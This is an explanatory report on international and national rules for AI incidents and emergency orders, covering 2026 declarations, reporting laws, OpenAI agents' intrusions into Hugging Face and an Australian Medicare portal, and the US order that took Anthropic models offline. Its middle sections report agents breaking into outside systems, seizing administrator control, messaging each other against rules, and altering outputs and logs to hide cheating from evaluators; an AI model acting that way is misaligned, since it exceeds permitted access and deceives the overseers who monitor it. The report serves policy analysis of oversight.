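# Binding international rules for AI incidents and emergency powers over AI developers

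## What makes an international rule binding, and where AI rules stand

International rules on AI incidents are the treaties, declarations and standards governments use to try to deal with cross-border harm from AI systems. Companies in the United States and China build most frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), but people use them almost everywhere. A government whose hospitals or banks are harmed by a dangerous model may therefore have no authority over the developer, the company that trains the model and decides on its release. As of December 2026, no worldwide body can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The European Commission can do so for the EU market. In June 2026, a US export-control directive had nearly the same effect when it led Anthropic to take two models offline for all users.

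Several governments now want a stronger international body for AI. Older institutions that deal with epidemics, nuclear accidents, money laundering, food trade and threats to peace have already met the problems it would face: how to attach consequences to refusal, how to decide quickly, and how much control states will give it over their own firms.

### How a state becomes bound

A treaty binds a state because the state has agreed to it. The general rules are set out in another treaty, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A state usually agrees in two steps. It first signs, which signals that it intends to join and obliges it not to undermine the treaty's purpose in the meantime. It then ratifies, often after a vote in parliament. The treaty's duties apply to the state once it has ratified and the treaty is in force. A state that never joins has no duties under the treaty, and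 many treaties let a party leave after giving notice.

A party that breaks a binding obligation commits a legal wrong, whether or not it is penalized. Often there is no penalty, because an international court can normally hear a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. Enforcement means putting pressure on a party that refuses to comply, through fines, sanctions, court orders or exclusion from a market. Many treaties do not provide for enforcement, though some do.

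AI already has a treaty of this kind, the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In February 2025, Global Affairs Canada's *Canada signs the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) announced that Canada had joined 11 other countries and the European Union as an early signatory. Canada would still have to ratify the convention to be bound by its duties.

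A declaration skips these steps. Leaders sign it, but nobody ratifies it and it creates no legal duty, so lawyers class it as soft law, or advisory guidance. Its advantages are that governments can agree on one in weeks and that companies can sign it too, which they cannot do with an ordinary treaty.

Technical standards are advisory too, until a law or contract makes them compulsory. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, is working on standards for identifying and suspending AI agents. Such standards can define what an agent's operator must be able to do. They cannot determine who must comply, who inspects, or what the penalty is for failure, as Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out. Governments have to decide these things, and China's has partly done so. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of the law on halting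 AI systems, describes a technical committee's safety document that is not formally a national standard but is used as the benchmark when providers file their generative AI services with the authorities.

Even a ratified treaty normally imposes duties on states rather than companies. Suppose a treaty obliged its parties to make developers report serious incidents, meaning events that cross a threshold of harm or danger set in a law or code. Each party would need a national law requiring those reports and a national regulator or court to enforce it. A party might legislate late or weakly. A state outside the treaty would not have to legislate at all, so the treaty would miss the most important developer if that firm had its headquarters there.

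A supranational body can bind states or firms more directly, because each state does not have to consent to each decision. The European Union is the main example. Its member states consented once, in the founding treaties, and EU regulations now apply to companies without any further national act. But the EU's reach over a company depends on that company's business in the EU market.

Governments and courts also sometimes try to apply their rules and orders abroad on their own authority, which lawyers call extraterritorial effect. There is no settled rule on how far they may go. Perez contrasts two search engine cases. In *Equustek*, the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order that Google remove results worldwide, while in *Google v. CNIL*, the EU's Court of Justice declined to require worldwide removal. He leaves open what the disagreement means for orders against AI systems.

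These routes differ in how much sovereignty a state gives up, meaning control over who makes binding decisions on its territory and firms. A state that agrees to pass on incident reports keeps that control, while one that lets an international body order one of its developers to withdraw a model gives up part of it. Some states would lose much more than others. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places that host no frontier developer and must govern models from companies they can neither license nor tax. Such a state could gain influence by sharing in international decisions, whereas the United States and China would give up decisions they can currently make alone. The paper also reports the analyst Anton Leicht's argument that international instruments cannot bind a US government that treats sovereignty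 over domestic AI development as a strategic imperative.

### Reporting, recommending and ordering

An international AI authority can have the power to require a report, recommend action or order it without having the other two powers. Discussions of such an authority often fail to distinguish between them.

Two state laws on frontier models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require developers to report critical safety incidents to an authority. These include cases where a model deceives its own developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Perez notes that neither law authorizes anyone to interrupt the model during or after such an incident.

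South Korea has both of the other powers in a single article of an older statute on information services. The science minister may recommend that companies adopt an emergency shutdown function. The head of any central government agency may require a company to activate it to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and the company must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. That second power is an emergency order, which is a binding instruction to stop, restrict or withdraw something before the ordinary procedure is complete. Perez doubts it would work in a real emergency, because the power is spread across the whole central government and no institution is dedicated to it.

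Under Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, a serious incident triggers both the developers' duty to report and the authorities' power to issue orders. Developers must notify the authorities and must fix, suspend or recall the system. The authorities can also order a suspension or recall.

The distinction matters for speed as well as force. In an emergency, the response time that matters runs from an event or its detection to the first binding decision about it. A body that can only collect reports and give advice may publish a warning within hours, but the response time also includes the wait for someone with authority to act. Such bodies are common. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, and found only 22 percent of the relevant provisions in binding law. Almost every body that evaluates AI models lacked the power to act on what it found. Outside the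 EU, no jurisdiction in the sample imposed a binding evaluation duty on model developers.

### The declarations of autumn 2026

The international texts of autumn 2026 followed a summer in which AI agents under test broke into the systems of outside organizations. The first of these texts was the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched on 21 September, on the margins of the UN General Assembly. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 names: leaders or foreign ministers from 20 states, two of them Finnish, and the president of the European Commission. The states include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but not France, Britain, the United States or China. The Call stayed open to further leaders.

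The signatories ask companies for transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The word "mandatory" has no legal effect here, because a call cannot oblige companies to test anything. The proposed institution is also more modest than some coverage suggested. The Swiss outlet cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* said it would set binding standards, but the English text does not call the standards binding, and the institution's strongest emergency power would be to convene states. As Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*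 (2026) observed, the Call neither specifies the thresholds nor creates an agency, so governments would have to negotiate both.

Five days later Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards, which could be binding. A framework convention is a treaty that sets general duties and leaves the detail to later agreements. Balakrishnan wanted to start with comparable testing methods and cross-border incident reporting, and named distrust between countries as the obstacle. According to Biometric Update, it remains undecided whether an international body under the convention would have its own enforcement powers or leave enforcement to governments.

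Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the German civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, thinks a worldwide agreement is too slow an approach. He told the news agency AWP, in a story carried by cash.ch, that it would take years to negotiate, while the EU and the US government could already use existing European legislation and computer-crime laws against leading developers. He has a point about timing, but national enforcement leaves the decision with the few governments that have power over those firms, and many signatories of the Call are not among them.

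In the United States, by contrast, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls inside each company to monitor models during training and use, an internal team to check that the controls work, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to see that problems get fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* highlights that the controls should also keep models from hacking outside systems in unintended ways.

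The accord is legally voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". It has no penalties and does not specify who picks the auditors or which standards they apply. PYMNTS noted that companies also need not publish the audit results. The text does not address halting a model, so it is unclear what a board committee should do if an audit finds a danger that the company cannot fix quickly. The signatories acknowledged that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

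President Macron of France, who had not signed the September Call, hosted a meeting in Paris on 9 November that produced the fullest of these texts. In the declaration, developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities and known risks, supporting independent evaluation where appropriate, and building mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control, including during training and internal use. Governments commit to confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognize the need to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage across borders. All sides commit to sharing information about serious incidents and developing early warning systems.

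Some of this comes close to a notification duty, but the declaration lacks the reporting deadline, the threshold for a serious incident and the named recipient that would make one work. On a joint mechanism, the signatories only recognize the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". Developers promise to have the means to stop a model, but nobody gains the authority to order them to use it. The signatories do promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognize, so the declaration can be no stricter than those national rules.

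Government pages list different signatories. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six, without Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and notes that the list is still changing. Leaders of those three countries took part in the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), so the three probably joined after the first list went out. The texts also differ. The Dutch copy and the host's page, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), include verification among the areas that need urgent results, but the Canadian copy does not. A treaty has an authentic text and an official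 keeper who records the parties, because legal duties depend on what the text says and who the parties are.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not, though the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth, and noted that it contains no shared limits on risk. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the content, but that "it will never work" without regulators to follow up.

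The UN's next scheduled steps are discussions. The General Assembly holds an informal plenary on responsible AI on 15 December 2026 to build political support for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. The Assembly can only make recommendations on a subject like this; the Security Council is the UN body that can bind member states. Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators, wants the Assembly to open negotiations on Singapore's convention, and by 23 November it had signatures from 58 legislators in 36 countries.

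### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, examined forty instruments to measure how much of AI law provides for stopping a system. They came from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea, Vietnam and international bodies, and included technical standards and companies' own safety frameworks. He left out laws on particular activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes. He counted a provision as a binding stopping requirement if it gave an authority power to order a halt, obliged a company to carry one out, or required the system to be designed so that it could be halted.

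Seven instruments passed: the EU AI Act, Vietnam's AI law, two Korean framework acts, two sets of Chinese measures and California's AI Transparency Act. None is a treaty. The only treaty in the collection, the Council of Europe convention, contains no requirement to stop a system. Only the EU, Vietnamese and older Korean laws provide for stopping a system in operation, and only one provision, in the EU AI Act, applies to the general-purpose models that other systems run on.

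The count of seven is generous in one respect. California's law qualifies because a provider must revoke a customer's license within 96 hours if the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated, but the system keeps running for everyone else. The total of forty, however, makes binding law look rarer than it might, because it counts thirteen American statutes on companion chatbots separately. Counting them as one would leave 28 instruments, and seven would be a quarter of them. At least eleven of the forty, including the company frameworks and the White House accord, have no legal force and so could not have contained a binding duty.

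The second half of the study concerns practice. Perez took the May 2026 edition of the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near harms, and set aside 80 incidents to develop his method. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently code the other 1,400. For each incident, they judged whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, if anything did, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez resolved disagreements under rules he had fixed before applying them to the full set, and decided the hard cases himself. He excluded 187 incidents because AI was not judged central to the harm, which left 1,213.

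In 972 of those, about 80 percent, nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm. Of the 241 stops, 76 were private decisions, such as Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay in 2016, within a day of its first racist output. Government agencies or executives ordered 58, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers made 34. Only 32 came from built-in technical cut-offs, or kill switches. Perez judged that a stop was available but unused in 340 of the 972 unstopped cases. In the other 632, a stop was possible but not in place, and he found that 506 of these lacked legal or institutional authority rather than technology.

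The 80 percent figure is the more robust of the two results. The models agreed on what, if anything, had stopped the system in 80 percent of incidents, and resolving the contested cases the other way would raise the share without a stop to about 86 percent. But the figure is narrower than it looks, because a withdrawal after the harm is complete does not count as a stop. When a security robot ran into a small child at a Californian shopping mall, the mall docked its robots within days, but the incident still counts among the 972. An order to withdraw a model would often come at that stage, after one harm and before the next. The database also includes only what people report, and they are less likely to report a danger that someone quietly averted.

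The evidence for the finding about missing authority is weaker. The two models agreed on feasibility in only 60 percent of cases. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. No agreement figure exists for the split between legal and technical gaps. Perez's rule was to count harms from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps, but he acknowledges that many could be classified as technical. He also rechecked 24 incidents on which both models had agreed, chosen for their difficulty, and changed five.

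The pattern reverses for autonomous systems. Among those that pursued a goal over several steps with little supervision, technology was what was missing in 30 of the 35 cases where a stop was possible but absent. An international body with full legal power to order a halt would not have helped in those 30 cases. But 23 of them involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, too few to support much of a conclusion about frontier models. The data also end in May 2026, before that summer's agent intrusions.

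## The 2026 AI agent intrusions and the duty to report them

Two intrusions by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 showed how long outsiders can wait to learn that a developer's models have caused an incident. In June, an agent entered an Australian government statistics portal, and the government did not learn of it for almost twelve weeks. In July, other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The reporting laws then in force required little of OpenAI in either case.

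### Hugging Face: a victim without a suspect

The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. The company's own staff detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to law enforcement. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the whole attack to an autonomous AI agent system, but the company did not know which model the system used.

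OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives the developer's account. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later an internal alert flagged odd behavior by agents in a cybersecurity test. On 20 July investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies realized they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) announced this on 21 July.

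Perez writes that OpenAI traced the intrusion to its agents four days later, which is correct counting from Hugging Face's post. That was seven days after the intrusion ended and twelve days after the agents first reached the public internet on 8 July.

OpenAI also had earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the cybersecurity test. On-call staff investigated but advised that the run did not need to stop. After a second alert on 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. Staff took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses they had found, and testing resumed on 7 July. According to the report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet see how much the agents'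 communication mattered. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

That account of the warnings relies on OpenAI's own statements. The company asked two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis, but asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the decisions of 27 June and 5 July.

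### The Medicare portal: 83 days

In September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese and his deputy, Richard Marles, said that the agent got in on 18 June and that OpenAI told the government on 10 September, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Documents tabled in the Australian parliament in November show that the access occurred between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. The agent was researching public spending on medicines for an internal evaluation. It retrieved aggregate statistics and internal file names that were not public, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

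Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the rest from the tabled documents. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI searched through billions of training and evaluation runs, and its security team had recorded the Medicare access by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff first read the email the following afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

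OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the access and at least 29 more to tell anyone in Australia. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Albanese objected to the wait and to the use of a public mailbox. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* reported that the company later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. But the first delay was probably longer, and a deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident would not have shortened it.

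### What the law required

The EU and California both had reporting rules that could apply to frontier developers.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the European Commission's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | A serious incident | Without undue delay |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems on the EU market, to the authority of the member state where the incident occurred | A serious incident with an established or reasonably likely causal link to the system | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
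| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models | Companies that signed its safety chapter, to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | A serious incident involving the model | First report within 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

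Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, an incident is serious if an AI system has led, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Hugging Face intrusion does not fit this definition well, because the company contained it within days and few people would call a platform that hosts AI models critical infrastructure. The best arguments for a duty to report it would be that it damaged property or, if the agents had taken personal data, that it breached data protection rights.

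Another obstacle is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. OpenAI described the model that did most of the damage as an internal prototype that it never intended to release, so on a plain reading Article 55 does not cover it. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, is a harder case because it was apparently already public, although the copies under test ran with safeguards switched off. Perez cites a 9 July press report on the release of GPT-5.6, published two days before agents got into Hugging Face's production systems. If OpenAI had also put the model on the EU market by then, Article 55 covered it, leaving only the question of whether the harm was serious enough.

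Article 73 did not apply to either event, because neither involved a high-risk system on the EU market and the article did not take effect before 2 August 2026.

The Code of Practice comes closest to covering the Hugging Face intrusion. It is advisory guidance that companies can sign to show how they meet their duties under the Act, and OpenAI signed it. Its reporting commitment covers a model's entire lifecycle, and the Code lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches. On that reading, OpenAI owed the AI Office a first report by 25 July, five days after it linked its models to the intrusion. OpenAI could reply that the Code cannot widen the Act's definition of a serious incident, which excludes a breach that causes none of the four harms. Even if Article 55 did apply in July, the Commission could not fine a provider for breaching it until 2 August.

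SB 53 does not depend on a model's release, so the fact that an incident happened during testing is less of an obstacle to requiring a report in California. But three of the four kinds of critical safety incident the law lists require actual harm: theft of or tampering with model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) that leads to harm such as death or injury, loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Hugging Face's losses were far below these thresholds.

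The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer, and a regulator could plausibly argue that this occurred. OpenAI's technical report describes models tampering with their outputs and message logs to hide from the evaluator that they had cheated. The law exempts evaluations designed to elicit such deception, but this one was designed to measure hacking skill. The regulator would still have to show that the behavior materially increased catastrophic risk, and the statute provides no way to measure that. If the reporting requirement did apply, OpenAI had 15 days from discovery to report the incident. A large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Large developers must also send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models every few months, but that is too infrequent to provide timely warning.

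None of these rules plausibly covered the Medicare access. The model was not public, the harm was slight, and the agent got around an Australian website's defenses rather than deceiving OpenAI. Even if they had covered it, OpenAI would have had to report it only to European or Californian authorities. The Australian government found out because OpenAI chose to tell it.

The Australian government responded with a review led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The department's *Terms of Reference*, released on 24 September, covered reporting duties, thresholds and pathways, and linked the review to Australia's work on common international standards for incident reports. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the third, which is to "consider mandatory, time-bound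 AI safety reporting". That wording is weaker than the account in CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*, which reported that companies would have to report immediately when their models go rogue. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review creates no duty and sets no start date. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

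### A stress test of reporting triggers

Before either intrusion became public, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examined whether triggers like these catch the incidents they should. The paper reduces 27 possible considerations from AI law, incident databases and older fields such as health and finance to eight criteria that an assessor applies in order. The outcome is "escalate" if the incident needs international coordination, "alert" if other countries should get information or support, and "discard" if no international response is needed.

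They then applied the criteria to ten incidents, asking at which step each would escalate and on what evidence available at the time. They also changed details of the incidents to see what would alter the result. Five incidents escalated, including a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code, and two produced alerts. The criteria excluded the other three: an alleged ricin plot in India in which nobody had confirmed a role for AI, a military targeting system outside the scope of existing rules, and a school shooting in which AI was not a cause.

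From the exercise, Gomez and colleagues identified four design patterns that make reporting rules miss incidents:

- **Waiting for confirmed harm.** A developer may see its model help someone with a weapon, or see its weights stolen, but the injury happens elsewhere and later. They found that only SB 53's deception trigger works without confirmed harm, with a partial exception in the EU for fundamental rights.
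- **Judging each incident alone.** At its peak, xAI's Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualized images an hour. A single image might rate as moderate harm, while millions together rate as severe. The EU's digital resilience law for finance makes firms add up related incidents with the same root cause, but the AI rules have no equivalent.
- **Thresholds that nobody can test in time.** A developer's engineers cannot readily tell from their logs whether a model has infringed fundamental rights. SB 53's figures are clear, but they are so high that a breach affecting 10,000 people could fall below them.
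- **Treating a continuing harm as an event.** OpenAI estimated that around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. That harm has no start date from which to count a deadline.

The first pattern explains most of what happened under EU and Californian law in the Hugging Face case. On the third pattern, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado) suggests agreeing on measurable proxies before an incident happens.

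The exercise is better evidence that gaps exist than that the eight criteria would fill them. The team that designed the framework also applied it, and acknowledges that other assessors might judge differently. Two of the five escalations, the Grok images and the psychological harm, did not reach the required severity in any single category of harm when scored against the scale's descriptions. They escalated only because the team assessed many small harms as one large one. Because the team chose the ten incidents to represent high-risk areas, the results cannot show how often the criteria would raise false alarms.

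### The Hugging Face case, criterion by criterion

Gomez and colleagues assessed the rules as they stood in April 2026, so their sample did not include the Hugging Face case, which is a useful further test.

| Criterion | Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|
| 1. Was AI a cause? | Yes. Hugging Face had concluded this by 16 July, before it knew whose model was responsible. |
| 2. Do existing rules exclude the field, as with military uses? | No. |
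| 3. Did the incident involve help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of model weights or loss of developer control? | Yes, loss of developer control. The outcome is "escalate". |
| 4. Does it share a root cause with recent incidents? | Probably, with the events behind OpenAI's earlier alerts and perhaps with the Medicare access, which nobody had yet noticed. |
| 5. Is there harm of a recognized kind, and is it severe? | There is harm, but probably below the fourth of the scale's five levels. |
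| 6. Does containing it require international coordination? | Probably not. Hugging Face contained it alone. |
| 7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | There is no sign of this. |
| 8. Is it a near miss that reveals a weakness others may share? | Yes. On its own, this produces an "alert". |

Without the third criterion, the intrusion would probably produce only an alert. But Gomez and colleagues write that early escalation becomes a question when a developer observes a danger in production use, as distinct from internal safety evaluations. Taken literally, that would exempt an intrusion that began in a test. The exemption makes sense for a test that stays inside the laboratory, where testers are looking for dangerous results, but it makes much less sense once agents are inside another company's live systems.

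"Loss of developer control" also needs a definition. If it includes agents seizing an internal service, OpenAI had the evidence on 5 July, six days before the break-in to Hugging Face's production systems. If it covers only agents acting outside the company, OpenAI did not have the evidence until 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended.

### Early warnings and false alarms

Gomez and colleagues would require a report before any harm occurs when three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its consequences. They borrow the idea from the World Health Organization's rules, under which a state must report certain diseases from the first case. The Hugging Face case meets the first and third conditions. There were six days between the July alert and the break-in, and OpenAI held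 the agents' logs while Hugging Face saw the damage. The second condition is doubtful because Hugging Face recovered quickly.

They also argue that reporting must be mandatory because developers see most dangers first and have the least incentive to disclose them. This is persuasive in the Medicare case, where the Australian government did not know that anything had happened. In July, though, the victim noticed before the developer understood its own alerts, so a reporting system should also take reports from victims. Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server, and a body that received their evidence on 16 July and could question developers might have found the source sooner.

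The argument against early triggers is that they would produce too many reports. OpenAI says that reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by some unintended route, occurs in all current frontier models. If one run in a million resembled an attempt to escape, a billion runs would generate a thousand reports. The on-call staff on 27 June had only one alert to assess and still let the run continue, and a regulator with a thousand reports might do no better. Gomez and colleagues see the same problem with continuing harms, where a trigger that is always met provides no useful information. They propose that developers instead report abnormal changes from a baseline, but acknowledge that reliable baselines would need sustained data collection, probably across several developers.

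The harm from a false alarm depends on what the report triggers. A confidential notice takes some staff time and exposes some sensitive information, whereas an automatic suspension could cut off every customer of a model over a harmless anomaly. It therefore makes sense to set a low threshold for notices and a much higher one for emergency orders. The threshold for a notice could rest on facts that an engineer can check within hours, such as whether an agent has entered an outside system without permission or gained administrator control of an internal one. The administrator-control test would have required a notice about the July agents before they reached Hugging Face's production systems, and the outside-system test would have required one about Medicare by mid-August.

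Neither would have helped in the weeks before OpenAI noticed the Medicare access. A duty to report what a developer discovers gives developers an incentive to monitor their test runs less, unless the law also requires that monitoring.

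## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline

The United States has no statute for stopping a dangerous AI model, but in June 2026 its government used export-control law to get two Anthropic models withdrawn worldwide in one evening. It ordered Anthropic to deny the models to foreigners. The government made the decision in less than a day and followed almost no procedure. Several people have since proposed rules for future orders of this kind.

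### From release to withdrawal in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic says is better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity program. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block risky requests. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Another source said only that Anthropic had given notice several times and nobody had objected.

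On Thursday night Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, called officials about a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called senior officials that night or the next morning. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs Friday's events from anonymous sources on both sides, whose accounts differ. An official said the administration spent hours in talks early in the day but failed to get Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said the company was told in a 1 p.m. Eastern call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a national security threat, but was given no details. No legal order backed the deadline yet, and Anthropic let it pass.

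Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the binding order in a letter that Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m. It barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without a license, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m. The order came less than 24 hours after Amazon's call, and Anthropic carried it out in less than five hours.

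### Eighteen days of controls

The order applied "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), so how long it lasted depended on negotiation. Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

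Anthropic trained a new classifier aimed at the technique in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier succeeds over 99 percent of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organizations to use Mythos 5 again. The second letter, quoted by Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, also cleared those organizations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

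Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, report significant jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a model's safeguards) and set aside computing power for government testing. Lutnick cited the company's agreement to "proactively detect and address security risks" when he lifted the controls, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. The promises are voluntary, but Anthropic negotiated while its best products were off the market.

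Perez praises the way access to the models was restored, which happened in stages and depended on evidence. He notes that laws on stopping AI contain almost nothing on how a system should be restarted.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian technology with military uses. The department can do so through a public rule or an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The Anthropic letter was unprecedented in its breadth because it covered every foreigner in the world.

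The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Lutnick cited. One is a regulation on military-intelligence users from countries including China, Russia and Venezuela, so it is a poor basis for an order that also applies to Canadians and Kenyans. The other is a section of the 2018 act that permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before. The section is broader than the regulation, but it still requires an export, and a model like Fable 5 stays on its servers when a user abroad sends a question and receives an answer.

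*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers what the government could claim to be controlling. A model's weights are the easiest case, because they are the technology itself and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so controlling them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. A model's answers might also qualify, since the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items such as software for cyberattacks. However, Lutnick's letter named the two models without specifying any kind of answer.

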